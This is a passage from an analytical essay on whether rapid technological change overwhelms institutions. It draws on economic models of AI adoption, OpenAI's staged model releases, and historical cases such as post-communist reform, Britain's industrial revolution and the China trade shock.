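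Fast change can even be safer than slow change. Uecker (2014) found that rescue is sometimes more likely when a whole habitat deteriorates quickly than when it deteriorates gradually, especially if the animals or plants migrate a lot and compete strongly. This is probably because, in a slow decline, well-established competitors survive in the parts that are still good and crowd out the newcomers that could live in the bad parts. Similarly, in politics, industries that do well under the old rules may lose money and influence more slowly when change is gradual, so they can block new rules for longer.

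All of this evidence applies only loosely to institutions. A billion bacteria can produce a billion variations, and nearly all of the bacteria can die without harm to the survivors. A country usually has one patent office, which has to keep working while it changes. But officials, unlike bacteria, can foresee a problem and plan for it.

### What follows for the speed-alone claim

These models provide the clearest argument for worrying about speed. The first and third examination boards had the same capacity and faced the same change, but the change came faster for one of them, and only that one collapsed. So speed alone can make the difference between two otherwise identical cases.

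The models support a weaker conclusion than any version of the speed-alone claim. The prediction version, on which the rate of change is enough to predict the outcome, fails because boards with different response speeds can face the same rate and have different outcomes. The threshold version requires one critical rate for all institutions, but in the models the critical rate depends on response speed, the size of the change, the starting health of the system and the state of its neighbours. For small changes, there is no critical rate.

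The ratio version does better, but it holds only if conditions keep rising indefinitely. Only *r*/*α* then matters. A board that starts healthy survives when it is below 1 and collapses when it is above 1. When the change has an end, the ratio does not determine the outcome. At a ratio of 5, the third board collapsed and the fifth survived. The third would also have survived at that ratio if the total change had been 0.9 instead of 3. A defender could add a third speed, the speed at which a poor fit does damage. That would explain the difference between the third and fifth boards, but not why small changes are harmless at any speed.

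The models also assume that the system cannot influence how fast conditions change, an assumption Vasconcelos and colleagues build in by definition. This is nearly true of a school facing new chatbots, but not of a government that can slow a technology down, as the Tudor Crown slowed enclosure.

### Why nobody knows an institution's response speed

Vasconcelos and colleagues write that AI development outpaces the adaptation of regulators and other institutions "by many orders of magnitude". If so, *r*/*α* would be in the hundreds or more, and any large, lasting change would make the regulators fail. But Vasconcelos and colleagues do not estimate either speed, and nobody appears to have measured *α* for a real institution.

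The first obstacle is that *E* and *ε* need a common scale. Researchers can count the share of homework that a chatbot could do. The share that an examination board's rules are suited to is much harder to estimate, because the rules contain no such number and teachers would disagree about it.

Even with a scale, we can infer only the ratio of the two speeds from the size of a steady gap. The third and fifth boards show that this ratio is not enough to predict who survives.

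Institutions also tend to change in jumps, whereas the board in the model revises its rules a little every day. Britain introduced its driving test all at once, nine years after the national count of road deaths began. A system in the model closes about 63% of a one-off gap in a time of 1/*α*, so if the test closed that much of the gap, *α* was about 0.11 per year. If it closed only a quarter, *α* was about 0.03. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and the next reform might have taken three years or thirty. An institution whose speed depends on who is in power or how recently there was a disaster may not have a single *α*.

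Finally, there are few cases to learn from, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could repeat their experiment with fresh bacteria as often as they liked. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that researchers often have data on both the change and the outcome for only a few systems of a given kind, and lack general statistical methods for fitting models with abrupt collapses. The most practical start would be to apply Liu's measures of governance lag to many regulators facing similar changes, and to record how much of the problem each response removed.

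## Whether institutions learn by waiting or by using the technology

The examination boards in the last section catch up simply because time passes, but a real institution has to use the time to learn. Suppose a government keeps AI tutors out of schools for two years. The delay helps if researchers test the tutors in the meantime, or if teachers learn to work with them. Otherwise the schools go without AI tutors for two years and learn nothing about them.

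Economists have modelled when a delay like this is worthwhile. Their answers depend heavily on how people find out that a technology is harmful.

### When time teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, such as banking and schooling. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it would then suffer damage, and some would be unable to switch back. One of their examples is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they prove to harm learning.

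At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. *μ* is the probability that it is, and *λ* is the rate at which it would then show itself. As long as nothing happens, people become less worried:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear (*λ* = 0.05). *μ* falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty, and 3% after forty. The number of sectors using the technology does not affect these figures.

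A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. In the example, that means:

*Q*_N − *Q*_O > *μλη* × [*Q*_O/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*_N/(*ρ* − *g*_N)]

*Q*_O and *Q*_N are the sector's output with the old and new technology, and *g*_O and *g*_N are their growth rates. *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the gain from switching. On the right, *μλη* is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back, and the bracket is the sector's total loss in all later years if that happens.

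Sectors where the technology could do little damage therefore switch first, and others follow as concern about damage fades and the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman set *ρ* at 4%, *g*_O at 2% and *η* at one half, and vary the damage from one to five times output. The table shows how many years sectors should wait before switching, for two growth rates of the new technology.

| Growth of the new technology | First sector | Half of sectors | All sectors |
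|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| 3.8% a year | 9 | 48 | 59 |

The faster technology should be introduced earlier but spread more slowly. In year 36, for example, a sector where a disaster would cause damage equal to three times its output has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being struck and trapped by a disaster that year.

If the new technology grows at 2.6%, switching raises the sector's output by 24%, but if the sector became trapped it would lose the equivalent of 227 years of its present output. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of being trapped, the expected loss is 23% of a year's present output, so switching is slightly better than waiting. At 3.8%, switching would raise output by 91%, but a trapped sector would lose about 1,960 years of output. The expected loss is then 195%, so the sector should wait.

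Growth raises the loss so much partly because a more capable technology does more damage. Growth also gives the distant future more weight. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, damage a century from now counts almost as much as damage today, and a few years of missed gains hardly matter.

That result holds only if the harm grows with the technology and never ends. If a trapped sector could escape after 20 years, its expected loss in the fast case would fall from 195% to about 9%, and it should switch at once. The ability to undo a mistake can therefore matter more than the technology's growth rate. In the *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth calls for faster adoption if the damage stays constant as the technology improves. They think many of AI's dangers do grow with its abilities, because better-written disinformation, for example, does more harm.

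Unregulated firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy, and so switch early when it should be among the last. A single tax on all sectors cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if those are impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, leaving adoption unrestricted in the others.

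### When use teaches

The economist Joshua Gans accepts much of this reasoning but questions the assumption that people learn about harm merely because time passes. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this kind of learning *lab learning*, because it treats harm as something researchers could discover in a laboratory. He compares it with *learning by doing*, in which people discover harm only by using the technology.

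His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals *x*, the share of the economy that uses it. With no use nobody learns anything, and with full use everyone learns the truth. If *x* is between these extremes and no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from *μ* to:

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

When a government can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours adopting sooner. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, would do damage of 4 if harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A government that could learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it, the government should adopt at any chance below 39%. This cutoff follows from Gans's payoff formula, although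 his draft prints a different one. Between 25% and 39%, the government expects a loss in the first period but a larger gain in the second from knowing whether the technology is harmful.

If adoption is irreversible, whether a government should wait or start using a technology depends on how it sees the technology beforehand. A government that would otherwise adopt it everywhere should start with less, in case later evidence is unfavorable. If the government would otherwise refuse the technology, it may do better to allow some use, because favorable evidence could justify more.

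Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory as inside it, such as many drugs, building materials and other physical products. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Chatbots, for example, might at first make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage pupils, but later provide valuable personal tuition. A short test could find the harm and miss the benefit. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

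The information half of the Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used. Gans's model adds a way to calculate how much early use is worth the risk.

### One delay, two results

An education ministry is deciding whether to introduce AI tutors now or in five years. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the tutors harm learning. The benefit, damage and discounting are the same as before, but a school that adopts the tutors cannot go back, perhaps because it has lost the teachers it would need.

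If five years of research would have an 80% chance of exposing any harm, we can work out the value of waiting in three steps.

1. The chance that the tutors are harmful and researchers find out is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The ministry then never adopts them, so it gains and loses nothing.
2. In the other 84% of cases it adopts them everywhere. The chance of hidden harm has fallen to 4.8%, so the expected payoff is 1 − 0.048 × 4, or 0.81.
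3. Weighted by its probability and discounted, this is worth 0.84 × 0.81 × 0.9, or 0.61.

Waiting is clearly better than adopting everywhere at once, which gives an expected payoff of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in the first period and 90% of that in the second, or 0.38 in total.

Now suppose that only use can expose the harm. After five years without tutors, the ministry still thinks there is a 20% chance of harm. It has gained nothing from the first period. Its payoff is 0.18, so the same delay is now worse than adopting everywhere.

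| Schools using tutors in the first period | Research teaches | Use teaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 69% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.38 |

When schools can learn about the technology only by using it, the best choice is to start with about 69% of them. That is enough to make discovery fairly likely while leaving some schools free to stay out. If schools could go back to their old methods, adopting everywhere at once would be best in both cases, with payoffs of 0.81 and 0.92.

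Even when institutions can learn from research, with these numbers waiting beats adopting everywhere only if researchers have at least a 37% chance of finding any harm. That chance depends on money, skill and access to the technology. A government that wants a delay to succeed therefore has to find someone to do the research, preferably someone who doesn't profit from a reassuring answer, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

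A well-designed trial can also reveal more than its size suggests. In Gans's model, a trial in a tenth of schools has only a 10% chance of exposing the harm. A real ministry could choose the trial schools at random and compare their pupils with those at other schools. If this raised the chance to 80%, the trial would be worth 0.59, almost as much as waiting for good laboratory research. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accordingly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. But a trial will miss any harm that appears only when nearly everyone uses the technology.

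Gans leaves out of his model the large concern that AI could concentrate economic and political power. He doubts that governments would learn how to prevent this from either laboratories or markets, and thinks preventing it probably requires broader political reform. A legislature might understand that a company had become too powerful and still be unable to do anything about it.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

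If institutions learn about a technology by using it, they can also learn from each other's experience. Other countries could read the results of the ministry's trial without putting their own pupils at risk, so each has a reason to let another go first. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning.

Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, analyse this problem among individual adopters. In their model, nobody can undo the decision to adopt, and each adopter keeps producing information that everyone can see. Adopting now therefore speeds up learning for others, while waiting lets a person decide later with better information. People consider their own benefit from waiting but not what others would learn from them, so they adopt more slowly than would be best for everyone.

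Farmers may be too cautious about trying a new seed because they bear most of the loss if the crop fails. The firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model make the opposite mistake because much of the damage they do falls on other people. A social media company, for example, may bear very little of the harm from a new algorithm, so it may not be cautious enough. Governments may therefore need to encourage early use in one industry and restrain it in another, even if the technology is improving equally fast in both.

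### Workers who need time to move

A delay can be useful even if nobody learns anything about the technology. Workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones, which was Polanyi's point about enclosure. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2023) calculate how much a government should slow the spread of machines to give workers that time.

Lehr and Restrepo model the economy as a set of islands, each representing an occupation or industry. When a machine can do the work of some islands, wages there fall as the machine gets cheaper, while wages elsewhere rise. Only a certain share of workers on the affected islands manage to leave each year. For Americans in routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that share at 2.7%. At that rate, half of them would still be in those jobs after about 26 years.

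In the model, the best policy is a temporary tax on automation. For routine jobs in the United States, the tax would have been 10% to 12.5% from 1985 to 1995 and then fallen, reaching 4% by 2020 in the version that phases it out fastest. Without a tax, the affected workers lose the equivalent of 6% to 8% of their welfare. The tax reduces this loss to less than 2%. It keeps machines somewhat more expensive, which holds up wages in the threatened jobs while workers look for new ones. As workers leave those jobs, the tax helps fewer people, so the government can lower it.

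Lehr and Restrepo's work supports slowing the use of a technology but not its invention. In their calculations for automation and for Chinese imports, slower technological progress brings no overall gain, even without a tax. A small tax mainly discourages uses that were barely profitable, and the government can give the revenue back to households. If inventors had produced the machines later, wages in the threatened jobs would also have held up, but everyone would have lost the extra output and there would have been no revenue to share.

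A tax of this kind is a second-best policy, because a government that could identify displaced workers and pay them directly would have no reason to discourage machines. In practice, governments struggle to identify and pay these workers. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that a federal programme meant for American workers hurt by trade paid them less than one extra cent for each dollar of earnings they lost to it. One drawback of the tax is that higher wages in threatened jobs give people less reason to leave. If this effect is strong, the government should phase the tax out sooner.

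The right pace of change depends heavily on how quickly people can move to other work. Colombia began opening its economy to trade in 1990 and cut effective tariffs by 37.5% within two years, while workers were leaving the affected industries at about 3% a year. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that Colombia should still have had tariffs at about a quarter of their original level in 2000. The rapid cut would have been right only if about 20% of workers had been able to move each year.

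This supports the ratio version of the speed-alone claim, since the speed of the change and the speed of the response both matter. But the model assumes that some islands are unaffected and have higher wages. If AI took over most kinds of work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, displaced workers would have fewer places to go, and more time would help them less.

### Releasing models step by step

OpenAI has long argued that people should learn about AI by using it. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in four stages, from a small version in February to the full model in November. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This process resembles the updating in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, except that OpenAI was watching a growing number of users rather than just waiting.

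In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, Sam Altman argued that a series of increasingly capable releases would be better than one sudden leap to AGI (artificial general intelligence), his term for AI systems that are generally smarter than people. He thought gradual releases would let people see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and let governments write rules and the economy adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI would also learn from each release how to make the next one safer.

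Altman's argument depends on both learning by doing and the need for time. It is strongest when small releases reveal problems that later systems share, and developers can fix those problems before many people depend on the product. ChatGPT was a doubtful example of a small release, because it quickly attracted far more users than OpenAI would have needed to find most of its faults.

A release can also speed up the change it is meant to make gradual. Google announced a competing chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. If each release makes rivals hurry, society may get smaller steps but less time between them. Altman wrote in his essay that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, for example because releases were accelerating an unsafe race.

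OpenAI's stated position in 2023 was that releasing models would give society time to adjust. In July 2026 Altman said that developers might have to pace AI itself to allow that time, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. The attack on Hugging Face had shown one reason for this shift, since the harm came before there was any release the public could learn from.

### How to tell the two kinds of learning apart

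The rate at which people discover a technology's harms may depend mainly on how long researchers have studied it, or on how many people have used it and for how long. Suppose researchers have studied two similar AI tutors for five years, and ten times as many pupils have used one as the other. If the researchers have found about as many problems with both, time probably matters more. If they have found several times as many with the more popular tutor, use probably matters more. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that people look harder for faults in popular products.

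It would also help to record where each serious harm first came to light. Hospitals discovered through use that Epic's sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases, after the company's own tests had found it accurate. The tool had done well in those tests partly because it used doctors' prescriptions as a clue, and a more careful test could have caught this before any hospital bought it. For every harm that appears in use, investigators should ask whether an affordable test would have found it earlier. If the answer is usually yes, a delay with better testing would be worth more than the record suggests.

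Researchers would need records from more than one country to tell whether institutions learn by waiting or by using a technology. Someone who looked only at America's experience with thalidomide might conclude that Americans learned of the drug's danger by waiting, when the evidence came from its use abroad.

A government could also test the question directly. Before introducing AI tutors, it could ask researchers to publish the problems they expect, based on laboratory tests. It could then give the tutors to a random tenth of schools, and to the rest later if the results were good. If the trial revealed serious problems that the researchers had not predicted, the government would have learned something from early use that it could not have learned from the laboratory. Problems that appeared only after every school had the tutors would be the most troubling, because neither more laboratory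 research nor a longer trial of the same size would have been likely to find them.

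## What fast and slow transitions in the past show

Historians can look for transitions that were about equally fast but turned out differently. Such cases would count against the prediction version of the speed-alone claim. Historians can also look for transitions that happened at different speeds but turned out much the same. Either comparison works only if they measure speed separately from the outcome. Unlike a mathematician running a model twice, they can't change only the speed, because something else always differs between two periods or two countries.

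### Machinists and managers

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar compared how American workers moved into new kinds of job after two waves of invention. The first brought electricity and the assembly line to manufacturing after 1900, and the second spread information and communications technology (ICT) after 1980.

Adão and colleagues used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to score each occupation's exposure to the new technology. For the early period, the score is the share of the occupation's workers who had manufacturing jobs in 1900, so machinists and toolmakers scored high. For the later period, it depends on how much the industries employing those workers spent on ICT, so scientists, managers and instructors scored high. They then checked, census by census, how much faster the more exposed occupations had grown.

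| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| When employment in exposed occupations pulled ahead | by 1920 | after 2000 |
| Extra employment growth in a more exposed occupation | about 21% | about 13% |
| Relative wages | little change before 1930 | rose in the 1980s, faded after 2000 |
| Response of workers under 30, compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

"More exposed" here means one standard deviation above the average. Adão and colleagues report the growth effects as 0.2% and 0.1%, but the underlying numbers are differences in logarithms. Before 1940, the census did not ask about income, so the early wage figure comes from the average gap between manufacturing and other wages.

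After 1900, men over 30 moved into the expanding manufacturing jobs almost as readily as younger men did, but after 1980 older men hardly moved into ICT jobs. Those occupations grew almost entirely because young people entered them, and the growth became visible only after twenty years.

It is less clear that the two technologies advanced at the same speed. Adão and colleagues cite earlier research in which the prices of electricity and ICT fell at similar rates, although ICT spread more slowly. By that measure, the two technologies advanced at similar speeds but met very different responses. But the fall in computer prices depends on how it is measured, and estimates that allow for the growing power of each machine show much steeper falls. If ICT did advance faster, the slower adjustment to it fits the claim that speed alone decides whether institutions can adapt.

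### How far workers had to move

A comparison within the ICT period avoids this problem because all occupations faced the same technology in the same years. Adão and colleagues asked how much the work in each occupation differed from work elsewhere. They call this *skill specificity*, meaning how far the skills a technology rewards differ from those workers already have.

They describe each occupation by the shares of manual, routine and cognitive tasks in it, and measure the distance between occupations *o* and *p* as:

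*D* = Σ *x*_o × ln(*x*_o / *x*_p)

Here *x*_o and *x*_p are the shares of one kind of task in the two occupations, and the sum runs over all three kinds. For example, a hypothetical job that is 60% manual, 30% routine and 10% cognitive has a distance of 0.02 from a job with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. Its distance from a job with shares of 10%, 20% and 70% is 1.0, about forty times as great.

The occupations that gained from ICT tended to lie far from the rest of the economy, unlike those that gained from the manufacturing inventions. The same exposure to ICT also raised employment by about 60% less, and wages by more, in an occupation one standard deviation further from the others, which suggests that employers wanted more workers than they could find. The estimated effect on employment is even larger for the early period, but it is too imprecise to rely on.

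Adão and colleagues built a model of how this slows a transition. It works in four steps.

1. A new technology raises demand for workers in certain occupations, so wages there rise relative to wages elsewhere.
2. If existing workers already have most of the skills, many of them switch. The wage gap stays small and the transition is soon over.
3. If they do not have the skills, few of them switch and the gap stays wide. Young people notice it and train for the better-paid work.
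4. These newcomers replace older workers only as fast as the older workers leave. Employment shifts gradually, and the wage gap closes.

In the model, one worker in 36 leaves each year, so newcomers make up about 43% of the workforce after 20 years and about 67% after 40. Better schools can change what newcomers learn but cannot speed up their arrival.

In the model, both waves of technology arrive all at once and raise productivity by the same amount, but Adão and colleagues could reproduce both histories by changing only how easily existing workers switch occupations. If none of them could switch, people already working in 1980 would expect to miss about half of the adjustment in their lifetimes, compared with almost none if switching were easy. If a 1% rise in relative wages had immediately drawn 3% more labour into the new occupations, the welfare loss from slow adjustment would have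 been about a third smaller.

Several rival explanations fit the evidence less well. If ICT had merely arrived more gradually, wages in the exposed occupations would have risen gradually too, but they rose decades before employment did. Cheaper schooling in the early 1900s could explain why young people moved quickly, but not why older men did. Changing jobs was probably not easier in general in 1900, since many men had to leave a farm for a city to take a factory job. German data also count against the idea that computers suited the young better, because older and younger workers with similarly exposed jobs used them about equally.

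The study compares only two episodes and covers only men. No detailed record exists of the tasks in American jobs in 1900, so Adão and colleagues applied task measures from the late twentieth century to both periods. They do not claim that skill specificity explains the whole difference between the two waves.

Even with these limits, the result fits poorly with the prediction version. It fits the ratio version better, since older workers who can't switch are a slow response. But the same American workforce responded quickly to one technology and slowly to another, so its response speed depended on the kind of change, and no one could have measured it beforehand from earlier reforms. Causation also runs both ways, because a technology spreads as workers learn to use it, and a shortage of suitable workers may have been one reason ICT spread slowly.

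In a later summary for the University of Texas, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar write that the transition to AI could be fast or slow. Many people can use a language model with skills they already have, which would favour a quick transition. More advanced uses may need rarer skills, and then the transition could take a generation, as it did with ICT.

### Shock therapy

After 1989, about thirty countries had to replace central planning with markets, and economists argued fiercely about how fast to do it. Supporters of *shock therapy* wanted governments to free prices and trade, and in many cases sell state firms, within a year or two. *Gradualists* wanted them to go step by step. Unusually, speed was a policy choice, so this is about as close as history comes to a test of whether speed alone decides if institutions can adapt, although the change came from governments and not from a technology.

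Popov, in *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism*, tested both views on 28 countries. He used an index of how far each country had liberalised by 1995 and compared its output in 1996 with its output in 1989. Taken alone, the index explained 28% of the variation in outcomes between countries, and those that had liberalised more did better. The apparent benefit disappeared once he controlled for each country's starting conditions.

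He considered three starting conditions: how rich the country was, whether it had a war, and how badly planning had distorted its economy. He measured the distortion by adding up excess military spending, how far industry and trade differed from the norm for a market economy of similar size and income, and trade at artificial prices with other communist countries. Together, the three conditions explained more than 60% of the variation. Adding the fall in government revenue as a share of output, his stand-in for the decay of the state, raised this to 75%, and adding inflation raised it to 85%. Adding the liberalisation index did not improve the fit.

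Besides running regressions, Popov compares pairs of countries. Vietnam freed most prices overnight in 1989, while China had been reforming piecemeal since the late 1970s, yet both grew from the start. Both were poor and mostly rural, and both kept a strong state. A Chinese commune owned little besides land, so families could take over plots, whereas the average Soviet collective farm had 500 employees and shared barns, repair shops and stores. Ukraine and Belarus reformed slowly, but Ukraine did worse than expected from its starting conditions and Belarus did better. Popov attributes the difference to Belarus keeping stronger institutions.

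Public spending shows what he means. Between 1989 and the mid-1990s, spending on the ordinary work of government, such as courts, schools and police, grew by about a third in Poland after inflation, but fell to about a third of its former level in Russia. The Russian government kept nearly all its programmes going, half-funded and barely working.

Popov's evidence has weaknesses. He accepts that his regressions cannot cleanly separate the possible explanations, because they cover 28 countries and several of the explanations tend to occur together. A deep recession can also wreck a tax system, so weak institutions may partly have resulted from the collapse they are supposed to explain. An index of how far a country had liberalised by 1995 mixes the speed of reform with its extent.

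Godoy and Stiglitz made that last complaint about much of the earlier research. Their *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries* (2006) used several more years of data and found that faster privatisation went with lower growth, while legal institutions mattered a great deal. Katyshev and Polterovich's *Reform policies, initial conditions, and transformational recession* (2006) likewise found that output fell further where early privatisation had been more radical.

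Other economists disagree. *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (Bennett, Estrin and Urga, 2006) linked mass privatisation to faster growth in 23 countries. Dozens of studies have estimated the effect of reform on growth in these economies. Roughly a third of their estimates are positive, a third are negative, and a third are too small to distinguish from zero. *The Gains from Privatization in Transition Economies* (Zinnes, Eilat and Sachs, 2001) may explain some of these differences. It found that selling a state firm improved performance only in countries whose legal and other institutions had already passed a certain threshold, so a fast sale could help in one country and do nothing in another.

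### The reply from the rapid reformers

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets, published a defence of rapid reform in post-communist countries, looking back over 25 years. It found that the fast reformers, mainly in Central Europe and the Baltic states, had shorter recessions, higher incomes, better scores for health and education, and better institutions than the slow ones. Cato adds that none of these countries built its institutions first and freed its markets afterwards, so the order gradualists preferred was never tried. In its view, politicians who asked for more time often wanted it to enrich themselves and their friends.

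Slower change can strengthen opponents of reform, which is a serious objection to the idea that it gives institutions time to catch up. In several countries, people close to the government bought oil or metals at controlled prices and sold them abroad at world prices. Delaying the end of price controls kept them in business and gave them money to lobby for a longer delay.

Cato also argues that critics exaggerate the early losses, because official figures overstated what the planned economies had produced and later figures missed much unofficial business. These errors would also affect Popov's comparisons, particularly if they were larger in some countries than in others.

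But Cato's measure of speed partly depends on success. It counts a country as fast if it gained at least one point in the first three or four years on a European Bank for Reconstruction and Development index, which runs from 1 (a rigid planned economy) to 4.3 (an advanced market economy). Russia moved about as far as Poland between 1991 and 1994, but Cato puts it in a separate class, the "aborted big-bang", because opponents removed the leading reformer and reversed some of his work. There are good reasons for this distinction, but if "fast" means fast and sustained, the fast group consists of countries whose politics could sustain reform. Their success may be due as much to their politics as to the speed of reform.

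Both camps cite starting conditions to explain cases that contradict their view. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised Poland and Russia to reform quickly, argues in *Reforms in Eastern Europe and the Former Soviet Union* that East Asia grew because of its economic structure, and that gradual reform of the Asian kind could not have worked in Europe. IMF (1999) instead judged that starting conditions mattered less for growth than differences in policy.

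How fast a country reformed also depended partly on the conditions that fast reform was supposed to overcome. Popov cites research showing that countries with worse distortions expected deeper recessions and so put off reform. Other research he cites found that the result of the first free election largely determined the speed of reform, since countries where reformers won liberalised much faster. A simple comparison of fast-reforming and slow-reforming countries is therefore partly a comparison of easy and hard problems, or of willing and unwilling governments.

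Later evidence is mixed. In a revised account, Popov concludes that liberalisation did help growth once countries began to recover. Yet by 2004 or 2005, several of the slowest reformers, including Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, had passed their 1989 output. Official statistics from authoritarian governments should be treated with some caution, but the errors would have to be very large for all of these countries to count as failures.

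### Britain's long wait

The British industrial revolution was slow by modern standards. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who was writing about the misery of English workers just as this period ended. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

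Output per worker grew by about 0.6% a year in the period when wages lagged, and by about 1.1% a year in the period when they kept up. So workers did better when productivity rose faster, the opposite of what we would expect if speed alone decided whether institutions can adapt. The wage figures are contested, and some historians find larger gains before 1840. But Allen's series would have to be badly wrong for workers to have done better in the slower period.

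Allen argued in 2009 that wages lagged because the new machines made capital scarce and profitable. Owners took a growing share of income and reinvested much of it, and wages caught up only after they had built enough factories and railways to raise the demand for labour. In *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (2016), Allen adds that the size of the old handicraft industries also delayed the rise in wages. Machines destroyed the livelihoods of hand spinners and weavers, and average wages did not rise until those trades had largely gone, which took decades because they employed so many people. Edmund Cartwright patented his power loom in 1785, yet Britain still had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s.

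Parliament's response was slow as well. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. An 1819 law banned children under nine from cotton mills, but nobody enforced it effectively. The Factory Act of 1833 created the first government factory inspectors, four for the whole country. In 1847, three quarters of a century after Cromford opened, Parliament limited the working day to ten hours for women and teenagers in textile mills. Fewer than one adult in ten could vote in 1830. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, but most working men in the towns did not get it until 1867 or later.

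The same Parliament could also act quickly, so calling it a slow institution doesn't save the ratio version. In early 1812, when textile workers were smashing machines, it took only a few weeks to make machine-breaking punishable by death. It also passed thousands of acts enclosing open fields. Allen explains that enclosure by agreement, the earlier method, had needed the consent of every owner in the village. Under an act of Parliament, the consent of those who owned about three quarters of the land was enough, even if most of the villagers objected. Large landowners controlled Parliament, and how quickly it responded depended on who wanted it to act.

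Farmers in the open fields did adopt new methods. Research that Allen reviews shows that they took up peas and beans in the seventeenth century and clover and turnips in the eighteenth, although critics at the time, and historians long afterwards, thought that farmers with scattered strips could not improve. The open-field system was an old institution adapting to a slow change, but people with more power replaced it anyway.

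Allen's paper is mainly about Karl Marx, who thought that technology sooner or later forces institutions to change. Allen restates the theory more cautiously, saying that a new system of property and labour replaces an old one if and only if it raises productivity enough to cover the cost of replacing the old one. This condition depends on the size of the gain, not how fast it arrives. It also doesn't specify who bears the cost. The handloom weavers bore much of the cost of mechanisation and had no vote they could use to change how it was shared.

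Wages began to keep up with output before most workers could vote, and Allen attributes their rise to investment, so the timing does not show that reform raised them. Sixty years of slow change were still not enough to bring a prompt response on working hours, child labour or the vote. The government also helped to set the pace of change. The Tudor Crown had used its courts to slow enclosure, but in 1812 the government sent thousands of soldiers to protect the machines.

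### After the China shock

Chinese exports to the United States grew very quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010, and economists attribute a substantial part of the loss to the surge in Chinese competition, which they call the *China shock*. The shock made certain skills less valuable in certain places, as a new machine can, although, like the post-communist reforms, it was not itself a technology.

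David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson followed the affected places up to 2019 in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021). They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. To measure how hard the shock hit each zone, they took the growth of Chinese imports in each industry and weighted it by the industry's share of local jobs. Some of that growth might have come from American demand, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part due to China.

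The shock levelled off around 2010, but nine years later employment rates and incomes in the more exposed zones were still depressed. If speed had been the main difficulty, the hardest-hit places should have begun to recover once the change stopped. The regulator in the earlier example, which closed a tenth of its gap each year, would have closed about 60% of it by 2019. Over the whole period, the fall in manufacturing jobs turned almost entirely into lower employment, because few of the people who lost them found other work nearby or moved away.

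Among places that faced similar import growth, the damage was worse where fewer people had degrees and where one industry dominated. Coal towns, which had been losing mining jobs since the 1980s, showed the same kinds of harm, though not on the same scale.

Germany also faced a rapid rise in imports from China and Eastern Europe. Yet Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2014) estimated in *The Rise of the East and the Far East* that this trade left Germany with about 442,000 more jobs than it would otherwise have had. German factories sold large quantities of cars and machinery to the same countries, above all in Eastern Europe. The change was fast but of a different kind, and it raised employment nationally, although regions that competed directly with the imports lost jobs.

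*Places versus People* (2025), a later study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues, used records that follow individual workers. Employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but the new jobs were in services such as health care, education and shops, and mostly went to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few former factory workers moved into them. Most stayed where they were, and they never fully made up their lost earnings.

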